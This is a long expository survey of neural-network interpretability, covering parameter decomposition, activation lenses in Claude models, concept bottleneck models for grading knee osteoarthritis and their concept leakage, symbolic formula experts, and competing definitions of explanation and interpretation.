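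A high guarantee is therefore good evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against one, as Wu and colleagues say, because the result also depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a program. They wrote the program for the coset account, which wasn't their own, and concede that their program may have been too pessimistic.

The more common test is to change part of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Stander and colleagues did this for cosets, and the results fitted their account. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the results still favoured that account, so in this case the test couldn't distinguish a true explanation from a false one.

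The dispute over vocabulary mattered less than it first seemed. Both earlier teams used factors that mathematicians already understood, and both described single neurons correctly in all 100 networks. But neither team explained how the neurons combine to compute the function, and better names for the factors wouldn't have explained it either. Wu and colleagues do explain it, but only for about half of the networks.

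A proof can succeed without people understanding the explanation behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. A computer could in principle find a fast proof that no person can follow.

### Splitting the weights before naming anything

Somebody had to think of using angles or cosets before they could explain a network with them. Researchers who use parameter decomposition try to avoid needing such ideas in advance. They first split a network's weights into working parts, then try to find out what each part does.

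*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes an early version, which looks for simple components, only a few of which are needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call that version impractical because it needs too much computing and is sensitive to its settings. Their replacement could handle slightly larger networks and was better at finding the known mechanisms in toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

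In this version each piece forms one weighted sum of its inputs and passes fixed multiples of it on. A piece might add the first input to twice the second, then send double the result to one output and the result itself to another. With inputs of 3 and 1 the sum is 5, so the outputs are 10 and 5. A computer adjusts the pieces to meet four requirements as well as it can:

- Together, the pieces add up to the original weights.
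- As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the other pieces hardly changes the output.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is the strictest. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so the method must count both as important. A program searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most, and the pieces must still meet the requirement under those combinations. None of the four requirements involves words or concepts.

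Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. The result is only partly faithful to the original model. With just the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched briefly for damaging removals, the pieces held up fairly well, but they did not hold up at all against a long search, although the researchers doubt that complete resistance would be desirable.

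Some evidence suggests that the pieces reflect the network rather than the method. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With the comparison methods, the number in use grew with the number allowed. This doesn't prove that the same pieces would appear every time, which the pendulum variables did not do.

Researchers label each piece after the split by looking at the texts for which it matters and describing what they have in common. One piece matters for the word "it" and another for forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". An automated labelling method missed that two other pieces become active right after the first word or word fragment of a text, so their labels were wrong even though the exact weights were available. Some pieces also seemed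 to have two unrelated functions, which makes any single label misleading.

Example texts were of little use for understanding one pair of pieces, because one matters at 96.7% of positions and the other at 99.8%. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly the two interact at different distances in the text. The interaction was strong for the most recent words and weak or negative further back. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced the model's attention to recent words. They therefore learned what the pair does from its formula, before they had a name for it.

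They also changed by hand how the model predicts emotions. They probably couldn't have done this without labels, because somebody has to know which of the 10,000 pieces relates to emotions.

### Quantities with and without words in Claude

Commercial language models are far larger than this network. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that researchers need causal abstraction, which groups a model's internal quantities into a few variables that people understand. Such a grouping has to pass a test, such as replacing the network's internal values for 7 with those for 9 on the 12-hour clock. If those values stand for the first number in the sum, the network's answer to 7 + 8 should change from 3 to 5.

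*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests of this type on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers use a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for a pattern of activation for each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary. On average over many texts, that pattern makes the model more likely to say the word or fragment, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the work with a comparison to people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but aren't aware of how their brains adjust their posture.

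In one test, a model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

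They also gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. It answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top in successive layers. Further experiments confirmed that the model uses these values at those depths. A reader can therefore follow the calculation through its intermediate results. But the lens doesn't show how the model adds 4 and 17, whereas the five clock hands do show how Nanda's network adds. For Opus 4.5, then, the lens reveals the interpretable factors but leaves most of the function unexplained.

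In a different test, swapping number words often didn't change the answer as expected. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small whole numbers elsewhere, or that its patterns for numbers may not match the words for them.

The researchers split the activation pattern for a whole concept into a part made up of the word patterns that the lens finds and a remainder. The word part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variation, but it had much more influence than the remainder on what the model reported. When they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, swapping in another item's word part brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Some advantage was to be expected because the lens looks for words, though perhaps not such a large one.

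The model also uses the remainder. The researchers gave it text with lines of a regular length to continue. It broke its lines at about the right point, but the lens showed no numbers, and changing the patterns for numbers in the forties to those for the sixties made no difference. When they asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same change turned the answer into 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the change turned F into S. An explanation of the line breaking that was limited to what the lens shows would have left out the count, although line length is an ordinary concept.

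## A knee X-ray model built on concepts named in advance

The researchers who studied Claude and the adding networks looked for factors in models that were already trained. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues chose the factors first and then trained a network to use them. Their main example is a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its factors, which they call concepts, are findings that radiologists already look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. They wanted a radiologist to be able to ask whether a narrow joint space had led to the grade, or whether the grade would change if she reported a bone spur.

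Radiologists use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale for such grades. *Stacked Ensemble of Fine-Tuned CNNs for Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading* (2025) lists the scale's five levels as no disease (0), doubtful (1), minimal (2), moderate (3) and severe (4).

A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first, g, turns the image x into a short list of concept scores, and the second, f, turns the scores into a grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The image can affect the grade only through the scores, which form the bottleneck. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, write the same idea with probabilities:

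p(y, c | x) = p(y | c)·p(c | x)

Here c stands for the concepts, y for the answer, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the only concept is a bone spur. The first stage gives a spur a probability of 0.8, and the second gives severe arthritis a probability of 0.5 with a spur and 0.1 without one. The probability of severe arthritis is then 0.8·0.5 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.42. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the 0.8 to 0, and the result falls to 0.1.

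### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients. They kept ten concepts: joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and hardened bone, each at four places. They compared three ways of training the model.

- **Independent:** the second stage learns from the radiologists' concept values, although in use it receives the first stage's predictions.
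- **Sequential:** the first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from its predictions.
- **Joint:** both stages learn together. A computer minimises the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ puts the grade first.

They also trained all three versions to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
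|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using the concepts reduced accuracy for birds but not for knees. On the knee X-rays, the sequential model trained on a quarter of the data also did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. But knees are a favourable case, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

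Choosing the concepts before training also helped. When Koh and colleagues used linear readouts to recover the ten knee concepts from the ordinary network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

### Correcting a concept

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues had a computer replace the model's predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. Two replacements reduced the typical error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, though a radiologist making corrections in a clinic would also make mistakes. The researchers suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that this would need more careful studies with people.

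The independent model was slightly worse without corrections but the best of the three when the computer replaced all ten concept values. This makes sense, because its second stage had learned from true values.

A correction changes a number inside the model, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same feature changed in a patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling can improve the predicted grade even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

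In one joint model, correcting the concept scores made the grades slightly worse. Koh and colleagues had set λ to 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, and the scores no longer matched them well. The model still had a score labelled "bone spur", but replacing it with the true value did not improve the grade.

### A bone-spur score that carries something else

Even the labels in the knee data don't always mean what their names suggest. Radiologists assessed bone spurs only in participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some point. The dataset that Koh and colleagues used has a zero for everyone else, so a zero can mean either that a radiologist found no spur or that nobody recorded whether there was one. A value above zero also shows that the participant had arthritis in at least one knee at some time, which is close to what the model has to predict. Koh and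 colleagues merged grades 0 and 1 because the two grades were hard to distinguish using the concepts.

A score can also be a poor measurement. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) grades knees from similar named features. Its bone-spur grades had an average agreement with manual labels of 0.38 over four places, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. At the outer end of the thigh bone, agreement was 0.67 on the data used to choose the method and 0.10 on the 75 test images. The overall grade depended mostly on joint-space narrowing. Without that feature, the share of grade 4 knees that the system identified fell from 88% to 0%.

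Leakage, which is information in a concept score that doesn't belong to the concept, is harder to notice because it can occur even when the score identifies every spur correctly. Suppose 100 knees fall into four equal groups, and the first stage gives slightly higher bone-spur scores when the joint space is narrow, as it is in these severe cases.

| Knees | Bone spur | Arthritis | Bone-spur score |
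|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | no | mild | 0.1 |
| 25 | no | severe | 0.3 |
| 25 | yes | mild | 0.7 |
| 25 | yes | severe | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score correctly indicates whether there is a spur in all 100 knees. Spurs are equally common in the mild and severe cases here, so knowing only whether there is a spur gives 50% accuracy on severity. But the second stage can learn to answer "severe" for scores between 0.2 and 0.5 and for scores above 0.8, which gives 100% accuracy. A reader would conclude that bone spurs predict severity perfectly, when they don't predict it at all.

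Now suppose a radiologist replaces every score with its true value, 0 or 1. The second stage then predicts "mild" for every knee without a spur and "severe" for every knee with one, and accuracy drops to 50% even though all her corrections were right.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information the scores add about the answer once the yes-or-no concepts are known. In the example, the yes-or-no concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about severity, the same as a coin toss, and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

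### Digits that were never in the data

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu and colleagues, reports that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A score for wing colour, for example, should depend on the wing. They blamed joint training, which rewards the first stage for including anything that helps with the answer, and suggested training that stage without the answer.

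Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this doesn't solve the problem. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a model using those values could only guess. They trained the first stage on the concepts alone, then trained the second on the first stage's scores. The second stage was still right 69% of the time.

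The first stage gives each image a probability of being a four, which depends on how much the image looks like a four. A nine usually looks more like a four than a zero does. The two scores together therefore roughly describe the digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts drawn at random capture much of the data in this way.

Their second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only the first two. The answer is yes if both of those are positive and no if neither is. Otherwise it depends on the third number. They scored the models by the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Predicting from the true values of the two concepts scores 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999 because its scores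 for the first two numbers also carried information about the third.

Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare, unnamed score for the missing concept, but the score didn't reliably capture it. Removing the correlations between concept scores failed too, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it completely determines the square.

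### Measuring and reducing leakage

Leakage may not reduce accuracy, so an ordinary test can miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to predict that a person is male. The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the answer and compares how well their predicted and true values predict that answer. If the predicted values do much better, that is a sign of leakage. In the digit experiment, the predicted values gave 69% accuracy and the true values 50%.

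*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four types of concept model on leakage, which is how much more information about the answer a predicted concept carries than the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two types with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the answer also depends on the concepts. The comparison used one training run per model.

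The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial tasks whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer, as it should. But rounding treats a doubtful spur at 0.51 like a certain one at 0.99. The paper's alternative is to repeat the first stage with parts of the network randomly switched off, round each result and average them. This kept accuracy near 50% where the concepts were irrelevant and improved it where uncertainty mattered.

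Rounding isn't a complete solution either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc way of restricting information.

### Ten names and 3,151 weights

Even without leakage, naming the scores wouldn't explain how the knee model reaches its grade. Its second stage is a three-layer neural network with ten inputs, 50 units in each of the first two layers, and 3,151 adjustable numbers in total. A radiologist can read the scores for narrowing and spurs but can't see how the network weighs one against the other, or whether a spur matters more when the joint is already narrow.

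She can change a score and see the new grade for one patient. But if each of the ten concepts had four levels, there would be 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations to try. Páez's objection to LIME applies here too, because a few trials are weak support for a general rule.

The second stage can be simpler. For birds, Koh and colleagues used one weighted sum of the concepts for each species, though 112 concepts and 200 species still make 22,400 weights. They also tried a weighted sum for knees. It was about as accurate as the neural network before they corrected any concepts, but the corrections improved it less, and they couldn't explain why.

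### Formulas over named concepts

De Santis and colleagues replace the second stage with a small set of formulas, which they call experts. The first stage predicts the named concepts, and a separate network, the selector, looks at the input and chooses which formula to apply. With M formulas, the equation becomes

p(y, c | x) = p(c | x)·[p(1 | x)·p(y | c, t1) + … + p(M | x)·p(y | c, tM)]

where t1 to tM are the formulas and p(1 | x) is the probability that the selector chooses the first. In the linear version, every formula is a weighted sum. The symbolic version finds its formulas in three steps:

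1. Train the first stage and the selector together with small neural networks in place of the formulas.
2. Run symbolic regression on each small network, using the examples that the selector sends to it.
3. Put the formulas in place of the networks and adjust their numbers.

To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues train the second stage on true concept values and round the scores of yes-or-no concepts.

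One task is to find the horizontal position of a pendulum's ball from a picture. The concepts are the angle of the pendulum, θ, and the angle of a lamp, φ. The true rule is 8·sin(θ) + 10, and the method returned

8.00006·sin(θ) + 9.99994

It correctly left out the lamp. The linear version gave 2.3583·θ − 0.0042·φ + 10.0064. When the pendulum is horizontal, at 90 degrees (1.571 radians), the true position is 18, but the linear formula gives about 13.7. The researchers who worked from pendulum videos had to find out afterwards what their variables meant, but here the angle was named from the start, so the search only had to find the sine.

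In another task, a picture shows two digits with an arithmetic sign between them. The concepts are the digits, and the selector has to pick the operation. The method recovered multiplication, division and addition, but in the printed example its formula for subtraction was the first digit minus 0.83 times the second, which gives about 3.7 for 7 − 4. In a task with a set of white shapes, the true formula was an exponential of a sine and a cosine. The method sometimes found it, but on average its formulas were about 10 to 13 edits away.

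The next table compares the method with an ordinary network. The figures are average errors for the first three tasks, where lower is better, and accuracies for the rest.

| Task | Ordinary network | Symbolic formulas | Linear formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum position | 0.14 | 0.33 | 3.04 |
| Arithmetic with digits | 2.12 | 2.92 | 2.74 |
| Arithmetic problems in words | 0.79 | 1.33 | 2.63 |
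| 50 animals, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| 10 types of object | 87.6% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| 200 birds, 112 concepts | 81.7% | 69.7% | 70.5% |

De Santis and colleagues say that a search through such designs can match the accuracy of a black box without giving up interpretability. That holds for the animals but not for the birds. On the pendulum, even a version that received the true formula had an error of 0.24, because it still had to estimate the angle from the picture. An angle error of 0.065 radians, about the average for that version, can shift the ball's predicted position by 0.52. When the researchers replaced the predicted angles with the true ones, the symbolic version's error fell almost to zero.

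The formulas for animals are easy to read. With only nine concepts, the symbolic score for a squirrel was

0.52 + 1.87·gray + 1.33·paws + 1.39·solitary − 2.33·black − 2.05·fierce − 1.72·flippers − 2.48·hairless − 2.28·plains − 1.98·stripes

A gray, solitary animal with paws and none of the other features scores 5.11, while the corresponding formula for a deer gives the same animal −3.03. The bird formulas, however, have about 72,000 nodes in total, roughly 25 times as many as the formula for predicting when a sow will give birth.

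A user can also choose which operations a formula may contain, without retraining the first stage or the selector. With only plus and minus, the average error on the pendulum was 3.80. Adding multiplication reduced it to 2.12, and adding functions such as sine reduced it to 0.46. A user who doesn't know what a sine is can have a formula made of familiar operations, but its error will be much larger. De Santis and colleagues simulated these users and measured interpretability mainly by the length of the formulas, assuming that a user understands each symbol.

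### What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

A model limited to a list of named concepts can't use anything else. Koh and colleagues dropped eight knee concepts, including cysts, because almost no X-rays showed them, so their model has no score for a cyst. A fixed list also leaves out concepts that people don't have yet, like those the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

One reply is to give the second stage the image as well as the concepts. Koh and colleagues describe this side channel but warn that if a radiologist changes the bone-spur score, the network may still respond to the spur in the image.

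The selector in De Santis and colleagues' method is a narrower side channel. With the nine animal concepts and one symbolic formula per animal, accuracy was 74.4%. Replacing the formulas with neural networks gave 74.5%, so the nine concepts probably don't contain enough information to do much better. With two formulas per animal and the same concepts, accuracy rose to 96.5%, so the extra information must have come almost entirely from the selector, which takes the picture as input. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box, so a reader can't see why it picks a formula. But a choice between two formulas can convey at most one yes-or-no answer about the picture, far less than an open side channel allows.

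Leakage also bypasses the list of named concepts, but not everyone considers it a fault. The titles of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggest that some leakage may be acceptable. If the bone-spur score also carries information about the joint space, a patient who only needs the right grade loses nothing, but the score can badly mislead a radiologist who wants to correct it or learn from it how much spurs matter.

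The restriction can also help when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues add that the benefit depends on the concepts and the type of change, and that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't necessarily help.

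People can extend the list if it is too short. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing how well the raw scores and the rounded ones predict the answer. If the raw scores predict it much better, the list may be missing something, and a specialist can try to name it or split an existing concept into more useful parts. In the task with three numbers, the gap between 0.999 and 0.875 would show that two concepts weren't enough, but someone who knew the subject would still have to work out the third.

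## Published definitions that join, separate or order the two requirements

A radiologist who uses the knee model can read its ten named concepts, but she can't see how 3,151 weights turn them into a grade. Whether the model is interpretable depends on the definition. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) lists definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from 12 works, only two of which define both words. Researchers who define both often disagree about which comes first. The distance formula, y = x1·x2 + ½·x3·x2², is useful for comparing their definitions because a reader can see it with or without the names of its variables.

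### Meaningful inputs before any explanation

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of. They define an explanation as the collection of features in that domain that contributed to a particular decision. They count images and texts as interpretable domains, because people can look at them or read them, but not a set of undocumented input features.

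To interpret a class, a computer searches for the picture that the network rates as most likely to belong to that class, with a penalty for pixel values far from zero. A person can look at this prototype, but because the penalty is so simple, it is often an unnatural, mostly grey image. To explain a decision about one picture, the computer gives each pixel a relevance score and displays the scores as a heatmap.

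One such score is the square of the output's sensitivity to each input. For the distance formula at (3, 4, 2), the sensitivities are 4, 11 and 8, so the scores are 16, 121 and 64. Montavon and colleagues point out that these scores show what would change the output, not what produced its current value. Another score multiplies each sensitivity by its input. In a weighted sum such as 2a + 3b, these products add up to the output, but for the distance formula they are 12, 44 and 16, which add up to 72 instead of 28. The products add up to the output only for functions whose output doubles when all the inputs double.

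Anyone can calculate these scores without knowing what x1, x2 and x3 are, but under the definitions of Montavon and colleagues, the scores don't explain the output until somebody documents the inputs. This seems too strict, because the scores correctly show which input matters most to the model at that point. The definitions are also rather lenient in counting pixels as interpretable. A heatmap may highlight the edge of a bone, but the radiologist still has to work out whether the network responded to a spur or to a flaw in the image.

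Palacio and colleagues put the two steps in the opposite order. They define an explanation as a description of facts about the model, such as its weights or sensitivities, that helps people understand something related to those facts. Interpretation then assigns meaning to the explanation. Under their definitions, the scores 16, 121 and 64 can be given first and the names added afterwards.

### Explanations that nobody understands yet

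In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks have always been explainable. They apply four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In clinical use, the network agreed with radiologists about 90% of the time.

In the oldest of these accounts, a person explains an event by deducing it from facts and at least one general law. In the distance example, the formula is the law, the inputs (3, 4, 2) are the facts, and the output of 28 follows from them. Erasmus and colleagues explain the mammogram network's classification in the same way. They deduce it from the pixel values and two law-like premises: a statement of how all the weights turn input numbers into output numbers, and the rule that the most probable class is the output.

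A statistical explanation shows that an outcome was probable. Details of the training procedure and the training mammograms can explain why the network agrees with radiologists so often. The remaining two accounts describe causes or mechanisms, which in a network are the signals that pass between its layers.

None of these accounts limits the length of an explanation, so Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity can't make a network less explainable. It can make the explanation harder to understand, and how much harder depends on the reader. They define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. They describe several ways to do this:

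- **Cover fewer cases.** If a network computes the absolute value |x|, the simpler rule "the output is x" explains its outputs for positive inputs.
- **Approximate the model.** A decision tree can imitate a network, though an accurate tree tends to be very large.
- **Change the terms.** If an explanation mentions an unknown variable v, and v turns out to stand for tissue that looks white on the scan, one can replace v with those words throughout.

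Erasmus and colleagues add that a reader who understands one description may not understand another with the same structure. The distance formula written in the mixed variables r1 and r2 is an example.

This view contradicts Páez, who argues that traditional explanations of opaque models are impossible. It also implies that the 200,000 weights of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied explained how it adds before anyone had thought of describing the process with angles. Erasmus and colleagues accept that their view counts many bad explanations as explanations. They respond to the objection that an explanation must suit its audience by arguing that understanding requires an explanation, but an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding. For example, a student can recite a correct explanation before she understands it.

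The weaker part of their account is the replacement of v, which changes the subject of the explanation from the relevance of v to the relevance of white tissue. If v tracks a mark left by the scanner, the new explanation will be easier to understand but wrong. Erasmus and colleagues say such a replacement needs some justification, but don't provide a test for it.

### Form and scientific content

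Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use the same two words differently. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. A physicist can interpret Newton's law of gravity equally well whatever the value of its constant G, because the law's form stays the same.

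They consider all four combinations:

| | Connected with scientific knowledge | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Form understood** | Newton's law of gravity | formulas for the density of dark matter halos |
| **Form not understood** | none, as a rule | proprietary language models |

Dark matter halos are the clouds of unseen matter that surround galaxies. Astronomers describe their density with short formulas fitted to simulations. They know what the variables are and how each parameter changes the curve, but they can't explain why the halos have this shape. Explaining the shape therefore requires more than knowing what the variables are. Explainability in this sense is close to what Rowan and Doostan call interpretability, which also requires a connection with physical principles.

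Gambhir and colleagues leave one cell empty because a person has to identify some feature of a model before connecting that feature with anything. In an earlier talk, *Interpreting “Interpretability” In ML and Physics* (2025), Gambhir suggested only that models in that cell were rare, and gave surrogate models as an example. A surrogate is a fast imitation of a slower model, such as a neural network that reproduces a detailed simulation.

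According to the later paper, surrogates need little interpretability but much explainability. The network can remain mostly a black box as long as physicists know where it matches the simulation and where it fails. Gambhir and colleagues count even tests of where it matches and fails as partial interpretation. This preserves their rule but weakens it, because almost anything a person learns about a model's behaviour would then count.

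Other tasks have different needs. Interpretability matters most for a workflow that other scientists have to reproduce or debug, while a scientific discovery needs both. Gambhir and colleagues illustrate the second case with a search for a formula in gravitational data, which returns

V(r) = −G·M·m/r + α/r³

The first term is the gravitational energy of two masses, M and m, at a distance r in Newton's theory. A physicist of Newton's time could not have explained the second term. She could decide that the search had selected too long a formula, trust the model less, or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. She could tell from the second term's form that it matters most at short distances, but not which conclusion is right. Rowan and Doostan's unfamiliar term in the pipe equation raises the same problem. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do with a surprising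 result, because afterwards people can easily find reasons for what they already believed.

Names also help people understand a formula's form. Force is proportional to G, so physicists can call G the strength of gravity and predict the effect of changing it without a calculation. Gambhir and colleagues count this as part of interpretability, although they also say that interpretability doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. The two claims are compatible in this case because a reader can learn from the formula alone that G sets the strength of the effect, though not that the effect is gravity.

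### Two routes to the same answer

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as fully interpretable only if it meets both requirements, and proposes a test that involves the mapping as well as the function. Its example is a model with two raw inputs and one output.

| Object | x1 | x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
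| a one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that x1 means "is a one", x2 means "is red" and y means "is even". For the zero that isn't red, a person can reach an answer by two routes:

- **Run, then translate.** The model turns (0, 0) into 1, which translates as "even".
- **Translate, then reason.** (0, 0) translates as "not a one, not red". The only digits here are zero and one, so the digit is a zero, and the person knows that zero is even.

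The model is interpretable to this person if both routes lead to the same answer for every input. If m is the model, h the person's reasoning and τ the translation, the condition is

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x

Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model that passes the test for only some inputs is partly interpretable. A formula that approximates a network needs two tests, one between the network and the formula and one between the formula and the person.

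Their three rows leave out a red numeral one. A model that outputs 1 unless the object is a numeral one that isn't red would produce the same three rows. It would label a red numeral one as even, while the person would call it odd. A model that passes the test on a sample of inputs may therefore fail it on others.

A function can pass the basic test on every input without human-interpretable factors. Barbiero and colleagues concede that any function is interpretable in principle, because someone only has to find a suitable translation and a suitable way of reasoning. For the distance formula, a person can "translate" x1 as x1, x2 as x2 and so on, then do the arithmetic by hand. The result will match the formula's output for every input, such as 28 for (3, 4, 2), even though no variable has been identified as a velocity.

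Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the translation to be sound. They define a concept as a set of descriptions together with the set of objects that fit them, such as "red" and all the red things. A translation is sound if it keeps the same objects. Translating "red" into Latin as *rubrum* is sound, because the same things are red and *rubrum*. Translating it as *unum* ("one") isn't, because a red zero is red but isn't a one.

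### Semantic and functional transparency

Barbiero and colleagues say a model has semantic transparency if the test holds for its concepts, and functional transparency if the test also holds for the structure and parameters of the function that combines them. By these definitions, the knee model could at best have semantic transparency, because nobody can follow its second stage.

They illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a bell curve, known as a Gaussian, for a quantity y. In the version with one concept, c, the height of the curve is

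1/√(2πσ²) · e^(−(y − θ·c)²/(2σ²))

where the curve's centre is θ·c and σ sets its width. If c is 2, θ is 3 and σ is 1, the curve peaks at y = 6 with a height of 0.399.

A person may know what c and y stand for and still not understand this model. Barbiero and colleagues want users to be able to change θ or σ, or even replace 2π with 3π, and still reach the same results as the changed model. Replacing 2π with 3π leaves the peak at 6 but lowers its height to 0.326. The area under the curve falls from 1 to about 0.82, so the curve is no longer a probability distribution.

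This requirement is demanding. Many doctors and scientists use bell curves sensibly without knowing why the formula contains 2π, but a programmer who has to repair the model does need to know. The requirement makes more sense for people who modify models than for everyone who uses them.

### The cost of checking a table

If a model has 10 yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rows to check. If its output depends only on three yes-or-no concepts, there are 2³ = 8. Barbiero and colleagues turn this saving into a theorem. They claim that a person can check the test in fewer steps than the full table requires if, and only if, three conditions hold:

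1. There are fewer concepts than inputs, and they keep the information that the task needs.
2. Once the concepts are known, the inputs add nothing more about the answer.
3. The translation is sound for every concept and for the answer.

The proof in one direction is by counting. K yes-or-no concepts give at most 2^K combinations, and each combination covers every input that produces it. In the example, one row may cover more than a hundred inputs.

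But the eight rows cover only the step from concepts to answer. The translation must also be checked for soundness, meaning that each concept score is correct for the objects it describes. In the worst case, this requires looking at all 1,024 inputs. The theorem assumes soundness, and Barbiero and colleagues say that researchers usually train the model's concepts to match a reference set. Such a reference can itself be uncertain, as in the knee data, where the zeros for bone spurs are ambiguous.

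The conditions also allow a case that explains nothing. For a model that predicts whether a digit is even, the single concept "even" contains all the information the task needs, and its translation can be sound. The table then has two rows, from "yes" to "even" and from "no" to "not even". It is very easy to check, but the person learns nothing about how the model recognises an even digit. The theorem covers how much work it takes to check a table, not whether anyone understands the model.

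The "only if" part relies on the assumption that people check a function by going through its table row by row, but there are other ways to check one. Suppose a person and a model are both known to compute a weighted sum of 10 yes-or-no inputs plus a constant. If they agree when all the inputs are 0, and when each input in turn is 1 and the others are 0, they must agree on all 1,024 rows. These 11 checks are enough, and nobody has to find a smaller set of concepts. Wu and colleagues similarly used a network's structure to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input.

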